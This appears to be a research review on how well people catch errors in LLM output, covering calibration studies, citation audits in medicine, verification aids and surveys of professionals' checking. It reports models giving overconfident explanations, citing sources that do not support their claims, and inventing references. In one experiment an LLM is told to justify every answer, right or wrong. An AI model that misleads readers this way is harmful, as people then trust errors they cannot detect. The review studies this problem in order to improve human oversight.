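An LLM often contains information about whether its answer is right that the reader never gets. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the probability of the answer it gives can serve as a measure of its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this measure with the confidence of people who had read the model's explanation.

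In one study, 301 adults recruited online in the United States read LLMs' explanations of answers, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some read GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history. Others read GPT-4o mini's explanations of answers to trivia questions.

When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models were more confident in the right one 75–78% of the time. People who had read the standard explanations were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Assuming normal distributions, d′ is roughly 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by an average of about 29 percentage points, and people who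 considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

Steyvers and colleagues gave other participants a long explanation, a short one or only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

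Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why LLMs express more confidence in their answers than they have. Preference training may encourage long, detailed explanations because people tend to prefer them. The model may also write its answer first and then generate an explanation to fit it, even when its confidence in that answer was low.

Readers responded to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose answers are worded as uncertain when its internal confidence is low. They did this by keeping only the ratings for which the wording had matched the model's confidence. Readers' estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A professional might know enough to act on such a warning.

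Zhu and colleagues had less success with the same idea. They had small models rewrite their least confident answers to sound uncertain, which didn't help much and worked about as well as making every answer sound uncertain. One reason for the difference may be that Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the model's confidence varied widely, so readers could learn more from the wording. Steyvers and colleagues also asked people for a probability, while Zhu and colleagues asked LLM raters for a yes or no.

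Adding information from outside the answer worked better. For maths problems, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare the answer with several alternative answers and rewrite the reasons to point out disagreements. This raised error verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and mark the doubtful ones. This raised error verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09. Rewriting the reasons as numbered steps without new information lowered error verifiability on grade-school maths for all three models tested.

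### When the evidence doesn't support the claim

In medicine, readers can often check an LLM's answer against a source, and several audits have tested whether the source supports the answer.

In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assess 97 clinical trials in mental health for risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort a trial's results. The models answered a fixed list of questions about each trial and explained their answers. Software then searched the trial report for the five most relevant passages, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer.

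With the answer categories reduced to two, the models agreed with human reviewers 78–98% of the time, depending on the type of bias, but the passages supported only 60–65% of the models' answers. GPT-5 matched the reviewers' overall verdict on every trial, yet the passages supported fewer than two-thirds of those verdicts. Ashoo cites the 60–65% figure when discussing answers whose citations are all correct, but the study didn't test citations to the literature.

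The true level of support is probably higher. Measured support rose when Liang and colleagues retrieved five passages instead of one or three, so some of the missing evidence may have been elsewhere in the report. Some answers also state that a report gives no information on a point, which is hard to confirm with a passage. The small difference between models is more informative. GPT-5 reached 64.3%, only slightly more than GPT-3.5. Support and accuracy can still move together, since both fell by about ten points or more when GPT-5 had to answer with minimal reasoning.

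Results for newer models vary widely. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' quotes from clinical guidelines supported their claims. GPT-5.4's quotes fully supported 75.6% of its claims, about twice the share for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's larger V4 model scored higher than its smaller one, 72.0% to 59.2%, but GPT-5 mini scored higher than GPT-5.4. In a typical failure, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, with a quote that supported the aspirin but didn't mention the twelfth week. Most models did better when the instructions explicitly asked for a quote to support every point, so the results depend partly on how a model presents its evidence, as well as on its knowledge.

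In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior trainee on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam, but it invented or misrepresented a third of its references. It did so for right answers as well as wrong ones, so finding a bad reference gave a reader little reason to think the answer was wrong.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found something similar in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. They collected overviews for about 3,500 health questions and estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate when an LLM graded them against criteria written by physicians. On high-risk questions,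 where a mistake would do more harm, 17.6% of overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. Google writes these summaries for the public, so a tool for experts may do better.

Human authors are not a perfect standard either. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to check the citations in clinical guidelines, and the model classed only 54.2% as at least partly supporting the statements they were cited for. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 gave far more claims and citations than GPT-4o, but both models produced fewer supported claims than human experts.

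Developers can train models to cite evidence that better supports their claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares a medical model trained only to reach the right answer with a version also rewarded for citing its evidence faithfully. Two physicians examined 150 cited claims from each and found that the evidence failed to support 29.9% of the first model's claims and 5.2% of the second's. The sample deliberately included extra suspicious claims, so these are not the models' usual error rates.

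A reader can check a recommendation against a real source and still miss the error. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* describes how GPT-5 repeatedly recommended zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bones, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but it isn't recognized in cancer care. Three of the four experts marked the advice as incorrect and the fourth called it a hallucination. A doctor from another specialty who looked up the schedule might have found it in use for osteoporosis and been reassured.

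### Fewer errors and more visible errors

The number of errors that go unnoticed depends on how many the LLM makes and what share of them readers miss. If an LLM is wrong 10% of the time and readers miss 40% of its errors, four errors per hundred answers go unnoticed. If a newer model is wrong only 5% of the time but readers miss 80% of its errors, four still go unnoticed.

The results of Zhu and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation for real models. The last two columns are ranges because they depend on how many of the wrong answers the raters had accepted at first:

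| Questions | Model | Wrong answers per 100 | Share the raters missed | Escaped errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | OLMo2-7B | 24.6 | 28–53% | 7–13 |
| Grade-school maths | DeepSeek-V3 | 4.1 | 74–93% | 3–4 |
| Academic subjects | OLMo2-7B | 43.7 | 16–52% | 7–23 |
| Academic subjects | Grok-4 | 28.4 | 80–93% | 23–26 |

In maths, raters missed most of DeepSeek-V3's errors, but it made so few that they missed fewer in total. On the academic questions, Grok-4 made about a third fewer errors than OLMo2-7B, but raters missed at least as many. Some of Grok-4's errors may not be real, because the grading software marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find the letter of the chosen option. Raters who accepted a correct answer in an unexpected format would then appear to have missed an error.

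A professional can also keep looking for longer than these raters did, but has to weigh the extra time against the errors it would catch. In Lijo's model of checking, if 10% of drafts contain an error and an error takes five minutes to find on average, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and 0.85 errors per hundred drafts are missed. If a new LLM halves the share of drafts with an error to 5%, but its errors take ten minutes to find, the best checking time falls only to about 11 minutes, and missed errors double to 1.7 per hundred drafts.

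An employer choosing between two LLMs needs to know how often each one errs and how often its own staff catch the errors. Standard benchmarks measure only how often the model errs. To measure how often staff catch the errors, the employer would have to give them real outputs whose errors it already knows and count how many they find in the time they normally have.

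## Trials of sources, highlighting, uncertainty marks and forced pauses

Software can help people check an LLM's output by showing them the source, highlighting likely errors, displaying how uncertain the model is, or asking them a question before they can accept it. Some tools also check part of the output automatically. Most of the aids researchers have tested changed how people checked, but few clearly made them better at telling correct output from incorrect output.

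### Full article, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public, recruited online, check facts that an LLM had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers about details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers contained planted errors, such as Alberta instead of Scotland. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote both the right and the wrong answers.

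One group could open the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third saw an explanation written by GPT-OSS-20B, the same model that wrote the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
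| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Both aids saved time and made the work feel easier, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people who read the LLM's explanation missed about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for those who had the full article. This doesn't show in their overall accuracy because they hardly ever rejected a right answer. They were as confident in their judgments as the other groups, and they trusted the LLM that produced the answers more.

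People caught slightly more errors with the three paragraphs than with the full article, but they also rejected more correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it.

The aids made little difference when people checked simple facts such as a location. The gaps were larger for lists and summaries, where people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the LLM's explanation. Most statements in a summary of a patient's month are lists or summaries, so a psychologist may need the full notes to check them, even if three passages are enough to check a date.

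The researchers excluded data from people who hadn't opened the material they were given. The results therefore apply to people who use an aid, and an employer would still have to find out how many of its staff would use one.

### When the aid is another LLM

The explanations in this experiment were especially likely to mislead. The researchers told the LLM to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The LLM sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. When it didn't, participants had good reason to think an independent check had confirmed the answer. An LLM told to look for mistakes might have helped them more.

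Still, the experiment shows how an LLM can pass an error on. One model writes a wrong answer and another supplies a plausible argument for it, so the reader has two texts that agree. Their agreement is good evidence only if the second model could have reached a different conclusion. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, argue that an LLM checking its own output has the same biases that led to the error, so they built a checker that works differently.

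An LLM used as a checker can miss many more errors if it shares a misconception with the LLM it checks. Suppose an LLM gets ten of 100 summaries wrong and the checker misses one error in five. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the errors, two wrong summaries get through. But if five of the ten errors come from a misconception that both models share, the checker misses all five and one of the others, so six get through.

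An LLM can still be a useful checker. In Verma's study, models caught nearly every citation to the wrong case. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a stronger model's marks on doubtful claims helped raters judge answers, whereas rewording the reasons without adding information did not. An LLM that points to a passage is less risky than one that gives a verdict, because the reader can read the passage for themselves. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer. Earlier fact-checking research found such explanations promising, though they may not eliminate over-reliance.

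### Uncertainty marked by answer, argument or word

Many LLM products carry a general warning that the model can make mistakes. A more specific warning would tell people which answers, or which parts of an answer, to doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three versions of such a warning with 192 American adults who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions after reading GPT-4o mini's answers, four of which were wrong. Before answering, they could click on links in the model's answer or search the web.

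One group saw no uncertainty marks. A second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with a darker red for words the model had given a lower probability.

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the LLM 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no shading. A word may have low probability only because the model could have phrased the point differently, so the shading doesn't directly measure whether a statement is true.

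The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the LLM, but it did change how they checked:

| | No marks | Diagram of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people clicked a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Questions on which people searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Confidence in their own answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| Right answers | 65.7% | 64.6% |

Neither time nor accuracy differed significantly among the four groups. The people with the diagram did much less outside checking, but they may have spent the time studying the diagram instead. The single score and the shaded words had no detectable effect on clicks or searches.

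Less outside checking is a problem if the scores are poor. GPT-4o mini produced the diagram's scores itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their scores, because real models are often overconfident. A person who relies on such a score instead of searching the web can't catch an error to which the model gave a high confidence score. People with the diagram still searched more often when the LLM was wrong (on 33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%).

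Steyvers and colleagues had more success with expressions of doubt, but they chose questions on which the model's confidence varied widely. Villavicencio and colleagues balanced their eight questions for both correctness and level of uncertainty. If the right and wrong answers were marked with the same levels of uncertainty, the marks couldn't have helped anyone tell them apart.

The links and search panel were prominent in this experiment, and some participants said they checked because the questions were medical. People using an LLM at work may click less often.

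### Highlighted errors and omissions

Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on a task close to participants' normal work. Fortune (2024) reports that 140 of Accenture's research professionals took part. They had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, and could use as much as they liked of a draft by a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced.

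The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, describes three kinds of marks. Orange highlights marked statements that might be false. A list in blue below the draft gave points from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. Purple highlights marked text that matched the prompt or other sources and was therefore likely to be correct.

| | No highlights | Orange and blue | Orange, blue and purple |
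|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

Participants without highlights also missed more errors than those with them, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second.

The result on omissions is especially useful because the planted-error experiments with doctors didn't cover them. A list of missing points lets the reader decide which ones belong in the text without searching the whole source. Even so, the participants overlooked about half of the omissions.

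The highlights seem more likely to have helped by showing people where to look than by slowing them down, though the researchers describe them as friction that makes people think more carefully. The group that saw only orange and blue highlights wasn't significantly slower than the group without highlights, but detected three times as many omissions. The purple highlights made the work take longer without any clear benefit.

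A working product might not do as well, because the tool was hypothetical and people had helped prepare the highlights. Real software would miss some errors and flag some correct statements. The researchers also planted errors without highlighting them, which could show whether people neglect unmarked text, but the article gives no separate result for these errors and no false alarm rate.

The highlights don't seem to have taught people what to look for. Participants with and without them gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of errors LLMs make. Their finished summaries were 60–80% identical to ChatGPT's draft, so many of the draft's weaknesses could have survived.

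### Questions people must answer before accepting

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used such methods before LLMs existed. A doctor might have to go through a checklist or name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied cognitive forcing to advice from AI and found that it reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and staff can avoid a tool they dislike or click through its questions without thinking.

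Ghosh and colleagues then tested two kinds of forced questions on longer LLM output. Their 214 participants reviewed five pieces of writing, such as a news summary and an analysis of product reviews. GPT-4o had written a plan for each piece and a draft based on that plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

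Some participants had to choose a step in the AI's plan and state the assumptions behind it. Others had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, which the researchers used to judge which participants had noticed the error.

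Over-reliance was lowest among people asked about assumptions and highest among those asked what would happen if a step failed. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment suggests that the wording of the question matters, but doesn't show that asking a question is better than asking none. The control group may also have checked more than usual, because they too had to rate the draft and write feedback, with a bonus for good feedback.

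The forced questions didn't significantly change the overall workload. People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't detectably reduce over-reliance, so their ratings were a poor guide to whether the questions worked.

One of the paper's analyses appears to contradict its main result. After adjusting for differences between participants, Ghosh and colleagues report the lowest accuracy for the assumptions group, which had the highest accuracy before adjustment. The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the main results. The researchers may have reversed the coding by mistake, which would explain both discrepancies.

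Twelve other people tried the questions while thinking aloud. Many went back to source documents they had barely looked at before. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that wasn't in the material. A forced question may help by getting people to open the source, even if the question doesn't mention the error.

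### A risk dashboard for kidney and pregnancy care

A tool can make clinicians more confident without making them measurably more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, which estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year or that a woman with a multiple pregnancy will give birth early. A prediction model trained on patient records makes the estimate. An LLM from DeepSeek then writes a short interpretation, which appears beside a graph of the patient's risk and a list of the factors behind it.

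Sixteen clinicians at Chinese hospitals, including nurses and medical students, each assessed five patients with AICare and five from an ordinary digital record. Thirteen worked in kidney care and three in obstetrics.

| | With AICare | Without AICare | Clinicians in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 16 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 16 |
| Seconds per patient | 118 | 113 | 12 |
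| Correct assessments | 72.5% | 62.5% | 8 |

The changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant, but those in time and accuracy were not. AICare may have improved accuracy, but a comparison of eight people is too small to show it. The cases included some wrong predictions, but the paper doesn't report how often clinicians rejected them, so we can't calculate a detection rate.

Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk graph more than three times as often as junior ones, although the comparison covers only nine seniors and three juniors. One chief physician criticized the LLM for naming digestive disease as a concern when the patient's record had a zero for it. She could catch this because AICare let her compare the LLM's text with the patient's data.

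### Rules for dates and text similarity for sentences

Sigloch and Benzmüller built their checker for a German expert witness who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. A small model based on Llama 3 drafts his reports on his own computer. Simple rules then compare the dates, numbers and device identifiers in the draft with those in the source material. The rules treat 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but flag an identifier that doesn't match.

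Rules of this kind can't judge a sentence of free text, so the checker calculates how similar each sentence is to the source. It also compares in the other direction to find material that the draft has left out. The researchers tested it on reports with planted errors and omissions:

| | False content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
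| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

The checker did worst on whole statements, because a false sentence can use almost the same words as a true one. The paper gives no false alarm rate, so we don't know how many correct sentences the expert would have to review for each real error.

One expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. His total working time was 30% lower with the system, but the final review took twice as long. The flags may have given him more to look at, or he may have needed longer to check text he hadn't written. This is weak evidence because it comes from one expert and six reports. The trial also didn't compare the system with the same LLM without the checker, so the time saved may have come entirely from the drafting.

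A checker can also make human review worse if the reviewer comes to rely on it. Suppose an expert who reads everything catches 80 of 100 false statements, and the checker flags 72 of them. If the expert keeps reading everything just as carefully, and the statements the checker misses aren't especially hard for people to catch, the two together catch about 94. If the expert reads only the flagged statements, they catch at most 72, fewer than the 80 they would catch alone. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't measure over-reliance.

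The comparison for missing content would be harder to use on a summary of a patient's month. A damage report has to include certain facts, so a missing device number is clearly a fault, but a summary is supposed to leave out most of the session notes. Software that listed every omission would include the patient's remark about his family, but also hundreds of unimportant sentences.

### Rejecting more or judging better

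In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, d′ (how well people told right answers from wrong ones) was similar across conditions. Because it was calculated from group averages, the values are approximate, at roughly 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the LLM's explanation. The aids mainly changed how readily people rejected an answer. The passages made them stricter, and the LLM's explanation made them much more lenient.

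Greater strictness can still be worthwhile. Suppose only five of 100 answers were wrong and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. People with the LLM's explanation would then be right 95% of the time, compared with 84% for those with the passages, but they would miss three errors instead of one. If each missed error adds ten hours of work, as in Lijo's example, the two extra errors would add about 20 hours. The passages would lead to 13 more false alarms, which would take a little over two hours to resolve at ten minutes each.

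The same calculation for the uncertainty marks gives:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Single score | 45% | 23% | 0.6 |
| Diagram of arguments | 48% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Shaded words | 43% | 11% | 1.0 |

People who saw shaded words accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so they were more lenient but not clearly better at telling the two apart. People who saw a single score had the lowest sensitivity (d′), but Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference among the groups in how much more often people agreed with right answers than with wrong ones.

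The questions about assumptions look more promising on this point. People who answered them had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, though neither rate differed significantly from the control group's. We would expect both rates to be low if the questions improved people's judgment instead of making them more suspicious. Highlighting clearly helped people find omissions, but without a false alarm rate we can't tell whether misleading marks also led them to remove correct statements.

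The bonus and immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment improved people's judgment more clearly than any of these aids, perhaps because they gave people a reason to work out the answer themselves. Aids that only change how an answer is displayed don't give people that reason.

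## What professionals report about checking, and the time and effort measured

In trials, researchers count what people miss when told to review something. Most researchers who study how much professionals check in their own work have asked them, and professionals say they check most of what an LLM writes. Few studies have compared such answers with what people do. People can also misjudge how a tool affects their work. In one trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

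### Seven outputs in ten, line by line

The most detailed figures come from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six used an LLM at least once a week for clinical documents. Most used ChatGPT, and the most common tasks were referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries.

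These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in a patient's record. Almost two-thirds (64.3%) had at some point found an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if nobody had corrected it.

Experienced users may skim a routine letter and save their attention for the drug doses, so the figures don't mean that 30% of the drafts went into the record unread. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this kind of sensible selection from complacency using their survey.

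We also don't know whether people who checked a draft "line by line" compared it with the patient's chart or only read it through. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking drafts against the source record for omissions, but didn't ask how many people already do this.

Users who trusted LLMs more said they checked a smaller share of the output. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no consistent relationship and −1 means checking always falls as trust rises. With so few users, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to −0.06, so the true relationship may be fairly strong or almost absent. Trust may lead people to check less, or people who check less may come to trust the tool because they seldom see it fail. The users' average trust score was only 44 out of 100, and 73% were concerned about factual errors.

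Users who had found a serious error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who hadn't. In Lijo's model of checking, people check more when they believe errors are more common, so finding one would lead them to check more. But people who check more outputs also have more chances to find an error. Users who reported never finding one may have received good outputs or missed the errors.

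People reported even more checking in an older survey. In late 2024, Kim and colleagues asked 75 people in medicine and research, only 23 of them physicians, about hallucinations. When asked how they dealt with hallucinations, 51 people (85% of those who answered) said they compared the output with external sources. Eleven said they ignored the faulty output, and 11 said they stopped using the tool. But only 37 people reported encountering a hallucination, so at least 14 of the 51 must have been describing a general habit or what they would do if they found one.

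In *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals* (Tandon, 2026), an emergency physician described an AI system that suggested acute kidney failure because of a high creatinine level. He looked up the result and found that it came from an earlier admission. Another physician traced a misleading suggestion to notes copied forward from a previous visit and never corrected. Comparing the suggestion with those notes would not have revealed the error, because the two agreed. A kidney specialist said that checking the AI's conclusions independently slowed his decisions. Tandon interviewed only 12 practitioners, recruited through personal referrals, so these accounts don't show how common such experiences are.

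### What researchers did while someone watched

Watching people work gives a better picture of how much they check than asking them. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers, 11 PhD students and five who had recently completed doctorates, use LLMs for half an hour each. The researchers thought aloud while working on tasks they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarizing one. They didn't know the study was about checking.

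The participants called verification essential to research, and nine said they didn't trust LLMs. But six postponed checking until they needed the information for something they were writing. This saves time if they never use most of what they find. It is risky if by then they have forgotten which ideas came from the LLM or have already built on an error. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the postponed check may never happen.

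When a summary of a paper they knew seemed wrong, participants checked it, but they often accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read. One noticed that an LLM had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4v" and let it pass because it made no difference to her purpose. In all, six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. Some of these decisions were probably sensible. But checking only what seems wrong works poorly for an unfamiliar paper, because the reader doesn't know enough to recognize an error.

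One participant looked up a quotation that she suspected the LLM had invented. After finding its two parts in the paper, she accepted the next two quotations without looking them up. One successful check is weak evidence that other quotations are genuine, because even if one in ten were false, a person who checked just one would find it genuine 90% of the time.

Checking also failed when participants did try it:

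- One asked an LLM three times for sources in a new research area. It gave her fabricated references in a convincing academic format and repeated two links that were only partly relevant.
- Another opened a paper through a research tool that wrongly labelled it a systematic review. He believed the label and discarded the paper because he wasn't looking for reviews.
- Some searched a paper for the LLM's wording and found nothing, because the LLM had paraphrased the passage.

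Several professionals were misled by answers that began by restating their question. They took the restatement as a sign that the rest would be relevant, then read on and found that it wasn't. Some reread their own prompts, thinking they had made a mistake.

Most participants used versions of ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, and newer tools may give better references. Observation also has a limit that doesn't depend on the model. Visani Scozzi and colleagues could see a participant open a paper or hear one explain why checking wasn't worthwhile, but they couldn't observe most of the quick decisions not to check, because the participants simply read on. People can't easily report such decisions in a survey either if they never noticed making them.

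### Less gathering, more checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI. They said whether they had thought critically during each one, which could mean refining the prompt, checking the output or adapting it. They also compared the effort of six mental activities with doing the same task without AI:

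| Activity | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organizing and summarizing ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Each row covers only the tasks for which participants considered the activity relevant. Participants rated evaluation as taking more effort with AI about three times as often as any other activity. Lee and colleagues conclude from these ratings and the participants' explanations that effort moves from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it. For example, a nurse had ChatGPT write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics, but then had to compare it with her hospital's guidelines.

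The shift is only relative, because people said that evaluation also took less effort with AI in more than half of the tasks. That is odd if they now had more to verify. ChatGPT may have helped them check, or they may have checked less.

Participants' reasons for not thinking critically, or for struggling to, suggest that both lack of effort and lack of ability play a part. Of the 319 responses, 83 mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it, 58 mentioned difficulty judging the output, and 44 mentioned lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota said that he used AI to save time and had little left to think about the result. Eleven people said that checking wasn't their job. One of them wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left colleagues to check it, which works only if they know that nobody has done so yet. These counts come from free-text answers, so others may have had the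 same reasons without mentioning them.

### Why confidence in AI doesn't show lost ability

Participants rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, a person with a 60% chance of reporting it on one task would have about a 43% chance on a similar task where their confidence in the AI was one point higher. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence participants had in their own ability, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

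Lee and colleagues asked people whether they had thought critically, not how well they could do it, so the survey can't show that relying on AI makes people worse at thinking. A psychologist who lets ChatGPT correct the spelling in a letter may do no critical thinking and still be able to judge a diagnosis.

Task difficulty could also explain much of the correlation. People tend to be confident in AI on easy tasks, which need less thought. Lee and colleagues accounted for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but each category includes both trivial and difficult work. In 55 responses, people said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. General trust in AI, rather than confidence in it for a particular task, had no detectable relationship with whether people reported critical thinking. We would expect this if people judged each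 task separately, though the ratings for each task may also have already reflected general trust.

Each person also gave all their ratings in a single sitting. Someone who remembers a task going smoothly may rate the AI highly and forget having checked its work. The data don't show whether the confidence or the lack of checking came first.

To find out whether professionals lose the ability to check work, researchers would have to test them. They could have professionals review flawed work without AI, then repeat the test after a year in which some had used an LLM and others hadn't. If the detection rate fell only among those who had used an LLM, AI use would be a likely cause. If people reported checking less but still caught the same share of errors on the test, they would have changed their habits but kept their skill. An employer could then fix the problem by giving them more time or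 a better reason to check, without retraining them.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Those who used it mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

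Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%.

The completion times were also self-reported, but the programmers recorded them task by task and the researchers had screen recordings of much of the work. Estimating the time saved was harder, because the programmers knew how long a task had taken with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. The clinicians in Timișoara faced the same difficulty when they estimated that LLMs saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day. Stoiacovici and colleagues compared users with similar non-users and found no clear difference in how burdensome the two groups considered their documentation.

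Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of code the AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. Screen recordings show that reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time when they could use AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. Even if they had skipped the review and done everything else the same way, the task would still have taken about eight minutes longer than without AI, so checking explains only part of the slowdown in this trial. Writing prompts and waiting for answers also took time.

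Becker and colleagues didn't count the errors that the programmers missed. The closest measure is the time the programmers spent on corrections after a colleague had reviewed their code. Lijo calculates that this averaged 14.9 minutes per task with AI allowed and 9.7 minutes without, a difference that could be due to chance. It might also mean that the programmers submitted slightly worse code when they used AI, despite reading every line.

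The slowdown is uncertain because only 16 people took part. Becker and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Lijo used a method suited to small groups and got an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more. The average also doesn't show how many tasks AI helped with, and according to Lijo, the data are consistent with anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

The programmers' tools are now far out of date, and METR's later results suggest a gain in speed. Lijo reports that in METR's follow-up from late 2025, programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI by one method of averaging and 25% less by another. There were only nine of them, and METR warns that selection may have distorted the results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports a much weaker effect for newly recruited programmers, which METR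 calls "very weak evidence". The review describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, which doesn't fit the figures Lijo gives.

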